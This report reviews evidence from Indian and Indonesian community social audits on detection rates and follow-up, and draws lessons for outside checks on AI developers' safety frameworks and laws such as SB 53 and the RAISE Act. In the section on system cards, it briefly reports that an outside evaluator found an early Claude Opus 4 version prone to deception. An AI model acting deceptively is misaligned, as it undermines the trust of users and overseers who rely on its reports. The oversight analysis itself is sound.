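# Community checks on AI developers' safety claims: what social audits can teach

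## What a social audit is, and what AI developers have promised

In a community social audit, the people a programme affects compare the official records with what happened, and the findings are read out in public. Labourers and small farmers in the Indian state of Rajasthan developed the method in the 1990s to find out where the money for their roads, wells and wages had gone. India later wrote it into national law.

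AI developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now publish policies on how they will keep their most capable models from causing mass harm, and reports on the tests they run before a release. Much of the conduct behind these documents takes place inside the company, where users and independent researchers cannot see it. In social audits, outsiders have long tried to check a powerful body's account of itself. These audits offer evidence on what such checks catch and what happens afterwards to the culprits and to the people who did the checking.

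### Rajasthan's public hearings

The Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (MKSS), or Workers' and Farmers' Power Organisation, grew out of fights over land and pay. Mishra (2003), a journalist who had known the group since it formed in 1990, tells its story from the activists' side in *People's Right to Information Movement*. Many households in central Rajasthan lived on government relief work. The minimum wage in 1987–88 was 11 rupees a day, but men usually got 7 or 8 and women 5 or 6. At one irrigation site, 140 workers measured their own output to prove they had done the full task. The engineer agreed that they had, but they were still offered 6 rupees.

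Part of the explanation was in the muster rolls, which recorded who worked and for what pay. Officials billed the government for full wages and kept some of the money. They also listed people who had never worked. The labourers at each site shared one wage bill based on the amount of work done, so each added name reduced the work credited to the real labourers, and therefore their pay.

In August 1994 an underpaid villager from Kot Kirana brought a complaint to MKSS, which took it to a young civil servant, Nirmal Wadhwani. Wadhwani carried the registers from village to village and asked residents about the entries. He found bills for stone that nobody had bought, and a roll that listed eight days' wages for people who had been paid for five. He filed a police complaint against two officials over 58,000 rupees in false accounts. With help from a local politician, the officials then used money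 and force on the witnesses. Three women who had worked five days signed statements that they had worked eight. The officials confessed before a caste assembly, which fined them 1,100 rupees towards temple repairs. The police took no action. The district suspended one official and transferred the other to a neighbouring office.

MKSS responded with a public hearing, or *jan sunwai*, on 2 December 1994. Organisers read about a hundred names from the muster rolls to a crowd of several hundred. People came forward to say that they had never been to the work sites, and some of the names belonged to people who had died. The records also listed a revenue office as finished. The crowd laughed at the bills for its roof, doors and windows, because the building had no roof and only holes where the doors and windows should have been. When neighbours hear testimony together, it is harder for anyone to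 quietly pay a witness to withdraw it.

Jenkins and Goetz (1999), in *Accounts and accountability*, argue that only very local checks can catch the many small thefts that large formal audits miss. An accountant who checks that the vouchers add up can still miss forged ones. It takes a resident to know that a listed "labourer" actually runs the ration shop. Together, these thefts came to large sums. At a January 1998 hearing on five village councils, each council had at least 100,000 rupees (then about $2,500) unaccounted for.

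All this depended on getting the records. Before the Jawaja hearing of January 1995, village secretaries across the district went on strike rather than hand over copies, and said they would submit their books only to a government audit. Mishra reports that the hearing went ahead without the records and still got results. One secretary, who had taken 1,500 rupees from the housing grant of each of five Dalit families (members of the lowest castes), returned the money to their homes within 48 hours. Those families knew what they had lost, but nobody can testify in the same way about workers or loads of stone that exist only in the records.

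The demand for records became a campaign of its own. Rajasthan's chief minister promised photocopies in April 1995, but the order that followed a year later only let people inspect the files. Jenkins and Goetz call this nearly useless for an audit because a corruption complaint needs certified copies as evidence, and people who cannot read need time and help with technical documents. MKSS held a 40-day sit-in in 1996 and a 52-day one in 1997. Rajasthan eventually passed a right-to-information act, and the national act followed in 2005.

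In the same year, India's rural jobs law made social audits compulsory. The law guaranteed 100 days of paid work to every rural household that asked for it. Most states held the audits sporadically or never, according to *Social Accountability in the Delivery of Social Protection* (Schjødt, 2018). India has since repealed the law but kept the audits in its successor, according to Sowmya Kidambi, a former MKSS member who went on to direct the state audit body in Andhra Pradesh and Telangana (*Inside The Radical Promise Of Social Audits Under MGNREGA*, BehanBox).

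Clothing brands and their suppliers use "social audit" to mean a private firm's inspection of working conditions, which is better called a factory audit. The factory or its buyer usually pays for the inspection, and the firm reports to its client. Workers may answer the inspector's questions, but they do not choose them and seldom see the report. In a village hearing, by contrast, the affected people do the checking and everyone hears the result.

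### What there is to check at an AI developer

The first promises were voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, told the White House they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

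A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of that policy because it could not rule out that the model would give real help to someone building a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The tier added filters on weapons-related conversations and tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

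System cards are reports that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the one for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the outside evaluator Apollo Research had tested an early version, found it prone to deception and advised against releasing it. Anthropic wrote that it had since improved the model. Readers could test the released model but could not repeat Apollo's work, because the public never had access to the early version.

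Some of these promises are now legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as that report. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

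New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with much the same duties. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the differences: a new oversight office with power to write rules, a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It is uncertain how long the state laws will stand, because a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

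In Europe the main document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter send a report on each of their most capable models to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and publish at most a summary.

Someone can tell that an AI developer has broken a promise only if they can see both the promise and what the developer did. Sorting the promises by who can see both is therefore more useful than sorting them by legal force.

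| Promise | Where a developer makes it | Who could see a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety framework on the company's website | Seoul pledge, SB 53, RAISE Act | Any user |
| A report published no later than the model's release | SB 53, RAISE Act | Any user |
| A working way for members of the public to contact the developer | SB 53, RAISE Act | Any user who tries it |
| Published reasons for a material change to the framework, within 30 days | SB 53, RAISE Act | Any user who kept the old version |
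| Filters that stop a model from helping with weapons | Anthropic's framework | A skilled outside tester |
| Security testing before release | White House pledge | Staff and the testers they bring in |
| Protection of model weights against theft | Anthropic's framework | Staff, until a theft comes to light |
| Risk assessment of models in use only inside the company | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU code | Staff; regulators see what the company sends |

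Most promises that any user can check are promises to publish something. A user can see when a report is missing but is unlikely to notice when one is wrong. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about a company's compliance with its own framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But someone would usually need information from inside the company to prove such a statement false.

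The laws give officials much of the inside information but keep it from the public. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office may share these summaries only with staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's summaries are also confidential. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years.

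Even whether the acts cover a company depends on a private figure, the amount of computing power used in training. California's legislators seem to have noticed this problem. Under AGORA's text, when the state's technology department reviews the definitions each year, it is to aim for ones that outsiders can verify.

Employees willing to speak are the remaining witnesses, and they may be the only ones for the bottom rows of the table. O'Melveny explains that SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who disclose serious dangers or violations of the act, and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

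### Detection rates and the path to a remedy

The detection rate of a check is the share of all real breaches that it finds. A check that finds 30 of 40 breaches has a detection rate of 75%. Auditors know how many breaches they found, but they usually have no way to learn the total, since people who break rules tend to hide it.

The number of cases auditors report is a poor measure of how corrupt officials are. For 2025–26, BehanBox says social auditors reported 169,719 cases of misused money under the jobs scheme in Telangana and 93 in Gujarat. Kidambi thinks states such as Gujarat either held no proper audits or let local politicians interfere with them. That is plausible, but Kidambi used to run Telangana's audits, and the counts alone are not enough to confirm it.

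A falling number of reported cases is just as hard to interpret. Schjødt reviewed the research on the Indian audits and found signs that corruption had largely moved from the most visible kinds of fraud to less visible ones without shrinking overall. Where that happens, the programme looks cleaner because auditors report fewer cases each year, but they are detecting a smaller share of the corruption.

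Researchers can estimate the total number of breaches by checking a sample of sites so thoroughly that they miss little, or by planting breaches and counting how many the auditors catch. They can also compare two independent checks. If a second team finds 40 breaches and 30 of them are already on the first team's list, the first team's detection rate is probably around 75%. Something close to this happened in Telangana in 2022, when the central government sent more than 20 inspection teams, often at a day's notice. By Kidambi's account, they found few irregularities, and the social audits had already flagged those. Taken at face value, this implies a very high detection rate. But the estimate works only if the two checks miss different breaches, and a fraud that fools villagers who have the records in hand may well fool a visiting inspector too.

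After a breach is found, someone still has to report it, an authority has to uphold the report, and someone has to repay the money, punish the official or change the practice. Goetz and Jenkins (2004), in *Accountability*, similarly distinguish "answerability", making power-holders explain themselves, from "enforceability", punishing them when they have done wrong.

The losses at each stage multiply. In an invented example, outsiders find 50 of 100 breaches and report them all. An authority upholds 80% of those reports, or 40, and 20% of the upheld cases end in a remedy, so 8 of the 100 breaches are remedied. Perfect detection would raise that figure to 16 if nothing else changed. Remedying 60% of upheld cases, with detection still at 50%, would raise it to 24. If half the people who found a breach didn't report it, the original 8 would fall to 4.

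In practice, the links in this chain affect one another. Schjødt concludes from Andhra Pradesh that villagers need regular follow-up and feedback to see that the audits are worth their time. If nothing ever comes of a complaint, fewer people will make another.

Different bodies are often responsible for detecting fraud and for acting on it. Pande and Dubbudu (2017) point out in *Citizen Oversight and India's Right to Work Program* that in Indian states one agency detects fraud, a second investigates it and a third prosecutes. They object to earlier research that said the audits had failed to stop corruption without separating detection from what other offices did next. This objection is fair to the auditors, but a labourer may still be waiting for the money after an audit has detected the fraud.

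Even a remedy can be reversed. Jenkins and Goetz describe an elected village head who admitted at a public hearing to a fraud of 100,000 rupees and paid back half of it on the spot. The heads of neighbouring villages, with senior officials in the room, then persuaded her to retract the confession and take back the money. No one had taken action against her when Jenkins and Goetz wrote.

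## Village audits in Andhra Pradesh: what they found and what was done about it

Andhra Pradesh, in south-eastern India, took social audits of the rural jobs scheme further than any other state. By 2010 auditors had worked in all 23 districts of the state, which included Telangana until 2014, and village councils had been audited more than twice on average. Each audit produced a written report in a standard format, which let researchers follow the same villages from one audit to the next. Afridi and Iversen did this for 300 village councils in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (2014), whose title uses the usual abbreviation for the jobs law.

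### How an audit worked

The auditors first wrote to the subdistrict office that ran the scheme, citing its duties under the right-to-information law and asking for unrestricted access to the muster rolls and other project documents. In Rajasthan in the 1990s, MKSS had depended on a sympathetic official to get such papers, but in Andhra Pradesh the state's own auditors requested them.

A team of state and district auditors then travelled to the subdistrict's main town and recruited local people who had worked on the scheme. In a two-day workshop, the recruits learned the scheme's rules, how to run an audit and how to request records.

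The teams audited every village council in the subdistrict over about a week. They visited the labourers named in the muster rolls and asked whether the recorded days and wages were right. They were meant to check the records of every worker, though Afridi and Iversen doubt that they always did. Technical members of the team inspected the worksites to check spending on materials, because it takes some skill to tell whether a finished road contains all the stone that was billed. The teams wrote up each complaint on a standard form and backed it with sworn statements.

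A public hearing for the whole subdistrict followed, and every official who ran the scheme there had to attend. The auditors read out the complaints, those present checked the testimony, and the accused officials could defend themselves. The presiding officer then wrote a decision report, naming one or more officials as responsible for each confirmed irregularity.

Until 2010 the state had only a weak system for acting on these decisions. That year it set up a vigilance cell in its rural development department. From then on, copies of the decision report went to the relevant officials within days of the hearing, and the vigilance office issued an action report listing what had happened to each official at fault.

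At first the audits were run by a unit inside the rural development department, headed by a civil servant with help from a consultant who had worked with MKSS. In May 2009 a new body, the Society for Social Audits, Accountability and Transparency, took over. The society was still part of the department whose programme it audited, but it was autonomous, and its director was an independent consultant from outside the state government. The audits cost between 0.5% and 1% of the scheme's annual spending. In 2012 the central government told all states to set aside up to 1% for them.

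Home visits work well against an official who invents a worker or underpays a real one, but less well when the worker takes part in the fraud. Aiyar and Mehta, in *Spectators or Participants?*, describe how this happened in Andhra Pradesh. The field assistant, a contract employee who managed the worksite, would borrow a villager's wage passbook for a small fee, add the villager's name to the muster roll and keep the wages. An auditor who visited that villager would be questioning someone who had been paid to go along with the false entry. Field assistants also had power over honest workers. In Aiyar and Mehta's survey, 72% of the labourers had never applied for work, because the field assistant picked them.

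### Three rounds of complaints

Afridi and Iversen drew 100 subdistricts at random from eight districts and took three village councils in each. They counted only complaints that had been verified by the end of the public hearing. Some councils had fewer than three audits in the study period, 2006 to 2010, so the later rounds cover fewer councils.

| Average per village council | First audit | Second audit | Third audit |
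| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All complaints | 5.1 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Complaints about wages and work | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Complaints about materials | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Spending under audit (millions of 2006 rupees) | 0.89 | 2.25 | 2.31 |
| Number of audits with complaint data | 284 | 261 | 166 |

Most complaints were about wages and work, but irregularities involving materials were larger on average, at about 28,800 rupees compared with 10,300 for those involving labour.

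In the first round, villagers filed 80% of the complaints about wages and work, and audit teams filed 80% of those about materials. Labourers know how many days they worked and what they received, and they have a strong reason to care. They have less to gain from checking a bill for cement and are less likely to know what should be on it. Villagers seem to have learned from the process. By the third round, 60% of their materials complaints concerned problems that Afridi and Iversen class as hard to detect, such as bribes, poor-quality materials and missing spending records. The audit teams remained important because, from the start, most of the problems they reported were hard to detect.

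Afridi and Iversen reasoned that if officials expected to be caught and punished, the most obvious cheating should decline from one audit to the next. They compared audit rounds within the same subdistricts, adjusting for year, district trends and village features. They found no lasting fall in easily detected irregularities. Complaints that officials had failed to provide work dropped after the first audit, but by the third the drop was no longer statistically clear. Complaints about materials rose by an estimated 0.8 per audit in the second round and 1.3 in the third. Bribes and missing spending records accounted for much of the later increase.

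They conclude that the audits detected irregularities effectively but failed to deter them. They think officials continued the old frauds and looked for new ones that were harder to trace. The one hopeful sign they found was that the average sum involved in a labour complaint fell between the second and third audits. The evidence for this is weak, and the state was introducing computerised wage payments over the same years, which may have contributed to the fall.

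Afridi and Iversen suspect that public shaming reached only the lowest rank. Field assistants took the blame for most labour irregularities at the hearings, and they usually lived in the village and had to face their neighbours afterwards. Senior officials, who probably had more to do with materials fraud, usually lived elsewhere. The rise in materials complaints was also concentrated in subdistricts where the chief development officer changed unusually often. Afridi and Iversen suggest that politicians may have used these transfers to influence how the scheme ran.

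The finding that audits did not deter fraud applies only to second and third audits, because every village in the study had been audited and its first audit served as the baseline. The study cannot show whether villages with audits had less fraud than they would have had with none. Randomised trials such as the one in Bihar are better suited to that question.

The most common easily detected problem may also not have been theft. Unpaid or late wages rose from 28% of labour complaints in the first round to 48% in the third, an increase Afridi and Iversen attribute to administrative inefficiency. Fear of punishment for fraud would do little to speed up slow payments.

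The scheme also grew, with spending per council 2.6 times as high in the third round as in the first. Dividing the averages in the table gives about 5.8 complaints per million rupees in the first round and 2.7 in the third. The figure for materials hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.49. When Afridi and Iversen added spending to their statistical model, the pattern of harder-to-detect fraud remained, so growth alone probably doesn't explain it. But a labourer who heard that complaints had risen from 5.1 to 6.3 might wrongly conclude that a larger share of the money was going missing.

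The claim that auditors were good at detecting fraud can't be checked against a detection rate, because the only record of fraud in these villages is the one the auditors made. The increase in materials complaints from 0.42 to 1.13 could mean that theft nearly tripled, or that auditors became nearly three times as good at finding it. Adjusting for calendar year removes some of the effect of general improvements in skill and awareness, but not the effect of what people learned from the audits themselves.

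Afridi and Iversen acknowledge that their counts probably understate the fraud, partly because threats keep some villagers quiet. To check whether intimidation had distorted the trend, they repeated the analysis using only complaints filed by the audit teams, who should be harder to frighten, and reached the same conclusions. This makes it less likely that villagers' silence explains the trend, but the check could not detect fraud that both villagers and audit teams missed.

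### What happened to the money and the officials

Afridi and Iversen also collected the state's figures on follow-through in the eight districts from 2006 to 2013. The auditors recorded 107,387 irregularities, and the state held at least one person responsible for each. About 1% led to a dismissal or a criminal case. Another 2.4% led to a suspension, a formal charge, an inquiry or a similar step, and 14.7% to a lighter penalty such as a reprimand or a fine. For the remaining 82%, the official entry was "as per rules" or "close of action".

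The 1% figure needs careful interpretation because many of the irregularities, such as late wage payments, were too minor for each to warrant a dismissal. The figures on money are easier to interpret. The state had recovered about 13% of the 722 million rupees involved in the irregularities.

More than half of the recovered money came from one district, Medak, which got back 35% of its missing funds. The other seven together recovered about 7% of theirs, and Warangal only 3%. All eight worked under the same state government and the same audit procedure, so local officials must have had considerable discretion over whether to pursue the money. However, fewer than one in a thousand of Medak's irregularities led to a dismissal or a criminal case, so the district was not especially hard on offenders.

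In Aiyar and Mehta's figures for the whole state, which cover six rounds of audits, the punishment looks less lenient. The auditors implicated 49,194 officials, of whom the state dismissed 5,220, or about 11%, and suspended another 1,230. It filed police complaints against 163. An official whom the auditors named ran a real risk of dismissal but was very unlikely to be prosecuted. Both sets of figures can be right, because one official may be responsible for dozens of irregularities. Statewide, the government recovered 230 million of 1.41 billion rupees, or 16%.

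Few villagers who complained saw a result. In 2012 Aiyar and Mehta surveyed 206 labourers in eight Medak villages, deliberately including many who had complained or testified. Of the 125 who had raised a complaint during an audit, 112 said it was still unresolved. Some may have been wrong, because the audit had no formal way of telling people what had happened to their complaints. Officials usually made the decisions at the subdistrict hearing, which only 39 of the 206 labourers knew about, although 34 of those 39 went. By contrast, 83% knew about the door-to-door checks.

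The villagers could see who was still in office. Aiyar and Mehta found field assistants and postmasters still at work after auditors had named them in several rounds. Some officials whom the state had dismissed kept handing out work and job cards. A local politician told Aiyar and Mehta that the audits had frightened the scheme's staff at first, but that the staff grew less afraid because no one had started recovering the money.

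Disbelief in the findings became less of an obstacle over time. Some officials called the auditors illiterate or said they lacked technical skill, but lower-level officials accepted 55% of the findings in the first round and 85% in the third. Subdistrict staff also complained of heavy workloads and constantly changing rules.

Aiyar and Mehta think the response was slow mainly because of how the state divided power over its staff. The village postmasters who paid wages belonged to the national postal service, and the chief development officers answered to a different state department from the one that ran the scheme. Under government rules, only the body that had recruited an official could discipline them, so the rural development department could do no more than write to the postmaster's employer. The employer usually replied that the postmaster had left the service or that the findings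 were false.

Devesh Kapur of the University of Pennsylvania raises a broader doubt about social audits in comments printed with Afridi and Iversen's paper. He argues that Taiwan and South Korea ran reasonably effective anti-poverty programmes without them because they had a working public administration. India uses audits to get around an administration that works badly. Villagers can find fraud without its help, but they still need it to dismiss a postmaster or recover the money.

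### Karnataka and the audits that never took place

Andhra Pradesh's audits had unusually strong political support. Neighbouring Karnataka is an example of what can happen when auditors stop receiving money and records. In *Monitoring, Social Audit and Grievance Redressal*, India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national auditor of government accounts, examined Karnataka's audit system for the five years from 2019–20 to 2023–24.

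The rules called for an audit of every village council twice a year. In 2019–20 Karnataka's audit unit carried out 11,932 of the 12,042 audits due, a shortfall of 1%. In 2023–24 it carried out 5,154 of 11,902, a shortfall of 57%. Most of the drop came from a decision to hold one round a year instead of two, starting in 2021–22. But the audits in 2023–24 were too few to cover every council even once.

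The state blamed a lack of funds. Under the central government's formula the unit could have received up to 1.34 billion rupees over the five years, but it got 511 million, 62% less. It covered part of the gap with advances from the office of the commissioner who ran the jobs scheme, so it came to rely on loans from the people it was auditing.

In 2023 the state also appointed two serving civil servants, one after the other, to head the unit, and neither stayed a full year. The rules called for a retired official. The state could appoint a serving one, for a term of at least a year, only if three rounds of advertising had failed, and it had not advertised.

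When the auditors reached a village, the records were often missing. Over the five years, they could not check 48% of the spending they were supposed to verify because officials had not produced the records. The law entitled the auditors to those records at least fifteen days before the village meeting. In Afridi and Iversen's sample, missing wage records made up only about 7% of labour complaints, but that is a share of complaints, not of spending.

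Karnataka's official database showed that the state had recovered 94% of the misappropriated money it was due. CAG called this figure incorrect and misleading. The auditors had reported 1.87 billion rupees as misappropriated, and by November 2024 officials had reported what they did about 1.12 billion of it. They had closed cases worth 901 million without recovering anything. That left 219 million they considered recoverable, of which they had collected 207 million. This was 94% of the recoverable amount but 11% of what the auditors had reported.

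Some of the closed cases may have been mistakes by the auditors, but the state did not supply the details that would show whether they were. Even the 207 million is uncertain. In one village council, someone altered a payment receipt for 214 rupees to read 11,214. In another, officials used a single receipt for 43,517 rupees to close two separate cases. One subdistrict recorded 382,000 rupees as recovered when the true figure was 6,000, which an official there called an oversight.

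| Place and period | Money reported missing (rupees) | Share recovered | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight districts of Andhra Pradesh, 2006–13 | 722 million | 13% | Afridi and Iversen |
| All of Andhra Pradesh, first six rounds | 1.41 billion | 16% | Aiyar and Mehta |
| Karnataka, 2019–20 to 2023–24 | 1.87 billion | 11% | CAG |

The first two rows overlap because the eight districts are part of the state. All three percentages are shares of the money that auditors reported, not of all the money stolen.

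Karnataka's auditors had raised 355,393 issues of all kinds over the five years, and 91% of them were still open in October 2024, although the law allowed six months for follow-up. When CAG surveyed 400 people who had worked on the scheme, 48% did not know an audit had taken place in their village. Only 25 of the 400 were satisfied with the audits and their reports. The state government accepted most of the criticisms and promised to correct the problems.

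### The law that replaced the scheme

The central government replaced the jobs scheme on 1 July 2026, the date set in a Ministry of Rural Development notice (2026). The new law, *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (India Code, 2025), raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of paid work a year for each rural household, but bars work under the scheme for sixty days around sowing and harvest. Each state receives a fixed allocation and must pay for any spending above it.

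Social audits remain compulsory. The village assembly, a meeting of the village's adult residents, must audit all the works in its area, and the village council must give it the muster rolls, bills and other records, including digital ones. Anyone who breaks any provision of the act faces a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees. That is about the same as the average labour irregularity in Afridi and Iversen's data, without adjusting for twenty years of inflation.

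The ministry set out the details in draft rules, which it published on 7 August 2026 and opened to comment for thirty days (reprinted in TaxHeal's *Audit of Scheme Rules 2026 related to VB G RAM G Act 2025*, 2026). Karnataka had already failed to meet several of the main requirements, such as auditing every council every six months and providing records at least fifteen days in advance. The draft also requires officials to put the records online at the same time, in a form that anyone can search and download.

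Each state would need an independent audit unit. The state's principal accountant general, a senior government auditor, would chair its governing body, and the head of the rural development department could serve only as a member. The village auditors would come from outside the council they were checking, and at least a quarter of them would be from Dalit or tribal households. Village officials can put less pressure on outsiders, but outsiders know less about who really worked there.

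The biggest changes are in the follow-up. The unit would have 21 days after the village meeting to send its final findings to the programme officer, who runs the scheme in the subdistrict. The officer would then have 30 days to act and report back. If the officer missed that deadline, the case would pass automatically to the district coordinator, who would have another 30 days. The state would have to recover all misappropriated money within five months of the meeting and finish the whole process within seven.

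The draft also addresses the silence that Aiyar and Mehta found in Medak. Every action report would go before a monthly public hearing in the subdistrict, and each new village audit would begin with a reading of what officials had done about the last one. The audit unit could close a case only after the monthly hearing and only if it was satisfied with the report. This would make it harder to bury a case in a database, if the unit has the staff to hold the hearings.

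Senior auditors would also inspect a random share of the cases and carry out their own test audits. Rechecking recorded cases can reveal false or exaggerated findings, but not fraud that the first team missed. If the test auditors instead searched a random sample of villages afresh, India could have its first regular estimate of the detection rate.

The draft has the central government pay for the audits, up to 1% of the scheme's total spending, but sets no minimum. Karnataka's unit had received less than half of its own maximum. Under separate draft rules on funding, part of a state's allocation may depend, from the second year, on whether it meets the audit requirements, according to LatestLaws' *Ministry of Rural Development invites comments on draft rules*. This gives states a reason to keep the audits going, though a state could respond by closing cases on paper, as Karnataka's officials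 did, instead of holding better audits.

In November 2026 the ministry required the ombudspersons who hear complaints about the scheme in each district to attend at least three social audit hearings a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Ombudspersons must attend at least 3 gram sabhas a month* (2026). That would bring someone who can rule on complaints into the same room as the people making them. But Karnataka's ombudspersons already had more work than they could handle, with 1,597 of their 2,715 complaints still pending in July 2024.

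Under the draft, penalties and repayments would still depend on the people who run the scheme. The programme officer who receives the findings runs the scheme in the subdistrict, and the district coordinator who takes over late cases runs it in the district. The audit unit could refuse to close a case, but it could not dismiss an official or make anyone repay the money.

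## Randomised trials of community monitoring in Bihar, Indonesia and Uganda

Afridi and Iversen had no unaudited villages to compare with the audited ones they studied. In a randomised trial, researchers draw lots to decide which villages get an audit. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the audits are the likely cause. Researchers have run such trials on social audits in the Indian state of Bihar, on road building in Indonesia and on rural clinics in Uganda.

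### Bihar: fewer false names and fewer jobs

Bihar, one of India's poorest states, hoped to audit more than 6,000 village councils in the year from April 2019. In the 178 subdistricts where it did not plan to audit every council, researchers chose at random which ones to audit. *Do At-Scale Social Audits Improve Service Delivery* (2021), the trial's analysis plan, describes the design and the first results.

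An audit took about eight days and followed much the same steps as in Andhra Pradesh, except that each council had its own public hearing. Many of the auditors were women from village self-help groups.

The lottery put 2,178 councils in the audit group and 1,259 in the control group. The state audited only 873 councils (40%) in the audit group, and 26 (2%) in the control group. The researchers still compared the two full groups, whether or not each council had been audited. Comparing audited councils with unaudited ones would have lost the benefit of the lottery, because the state may have sent its auditors to the councils that were easiest to reach or had the least to hide.

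This comparison understates the effect of an audit, since most councils in the audit group never had one. The lottery raised a council's chance of an audit by 38 percentage points, from 2% to 40%. If an audit affects only the council audited, the whole difference between the groups comes from the 38 extra councils audited in every hundred. The effect on an audited council is then about 2.6 times the measured average (1 ÷ 0.38).

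While the audits were under way, councils in the audit group recorded about 118 fewer person-days of work than the control group, which recorded 1,141, a difference of 10%. Multiplying by 2.6 gives an estimated drop of about 310 person-days, or 27%, for a council that had an audit. This estimate would be too high if some councils on the audit list cut back because they feared an audit that never came. The drop began when audits started in an area and lasted for months, and the researchers found no sign that officials had moved the entries to other months.

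The records alone cannot show whether this was good news. If the audits frightened officials out of listing people who had done no work, recorded work would fall without any loss to honest labourers. It would also fall if officials opened fewer worksites because each one could now get them into trouble, or if villagers who heard about the fraud stopped asking for work. In those cases poor families would lose income, some of it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

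The researchers therefore planned to visit 274 of the councils in 2022. They would ask people named in the records whether they had done the work, and interview others drawn from the voter rolls. They would also offer to pass on requests for work to the local official, to see whether fewer people in the audited places wanted work.

Moore and Pande report in *Accountability at a Cost?* that the audits reduced corruption in the jobs scheme, where false names were the main form of theft. But the audits also reduced real work. The share of citizens who took part in the scheme fell by more than 50% in audited communities, though those who still got work received about as much as before.

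The auditors also checked a national housing scheme, which pays households to build a home. Theft from the scheme was mostly kickbacks to local leaders. The audits cut the kickbacks by 28%, so the households kept 7% more of their income.

Officials probably responded differently in the two schemes because nobody earns a wage on the jobs scheme until an official opens a worksite. That takes effort, and an official who can no longer add false names has less reason to open one. A housing grant is meant for a particular household, so when stealing becomes risky, the official can take a smaller cut and the project can still go ahead.

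The 50% figure is hard to reconcile with the records. If real participation halved and false entries fell too, recorded workdays should have dropped by more than the roughly one quarter they did. The choice of survey areas does not obviously explain the gap. The researchers chose them partly because the audits there had followed the lottery closely and the records showed strong effects, but recorded work fell by about as much there as elsewhere. It seems safer to conclude that many people lost work than to rely on the exact share.

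Some of the drop in wage spending after the audits was pay that labourers no longer had the chance to earn, so a state government that looked only at its wage bill might wrongly count the whole drop as prevented fraud.

### Indonesia: digging up the road

In Bihar, the researchers had to ask people whether fraud had taken place. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured theft without relying on villagers or auditors.

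In 2003, each of 608 villages on Java was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme financed by a World Bank loan typically gave each village about $8,800 for the work. An elected committee in each village bought the materials and hired the workers itself.

When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres by 40, at random points in each road and measured the layers of material. They combined these measurements with the road's length and width to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors also asked suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Olken then compared what the road should have cost with what the committee said it had spent.

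Some material is lost even when nobody steals, such as sand that blows off trucks. To correct the estimates for this, Olken built four short test roads with known amounts of material and had engineers measure them in the same way. After the correction, an average of about 24% of the reported spending was still missing. That figure depends on how accurate the correction is, but comparisons between villages depend on it much less.

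Olken tested two ways of reducing the theft. In some subdistricts, the villages learned before building began that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. The auditors would check the accounts and the construction, and read out their findings at an open village meeting. Olken assigned the audits to whole subdistricts because officials in neighbouring villages might otherwise worry that the auditors would visit them too.

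The other approach was to bring more villagers to the three meetings where the committee had to account for the money. These meetings were open to everyone, but only 30 to 50 people usually came, most of them from the village elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally sent the invitations. In each randomly chosen village, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations handed out. About half of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, which people could drop in a sealed box. A member of the research team summarised the comments at the meeting.

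The threat of an audit reduced the theft. Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% in villages without the promised audit and 19.2% in villages with it. Olken's estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and on whether they include small works such as culverts. The lowest estimate could be due to chance. Olken concludes that the reduction was about 8 points, or roughly 30% of the missing money.

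Auditors had not yet visited most villages when the engineers took their measurements. The few they had inspected during construction did no better than the rest, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered.

Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of the money went missing. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were breaches of procedure. Half of the villages had not kept their spending ledger properly, 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% lacked receipts. Villages with worse paperwork tended to have more money missing, but a missing receipt does not prove theft.

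Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so voters may have been a greater threat to them than the courts. The audits had their strongest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% there. Officials also seem to have found another way to benefit from the projects. The audits led to more project jobs for their relatives, and the auditors did not check hiring.

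The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and the forms brought in hundreds of comments per village. Villagers who received invitations were more likely to bring up corruption openly at the meetings. But neither measure clearly reduced the total amount missing.

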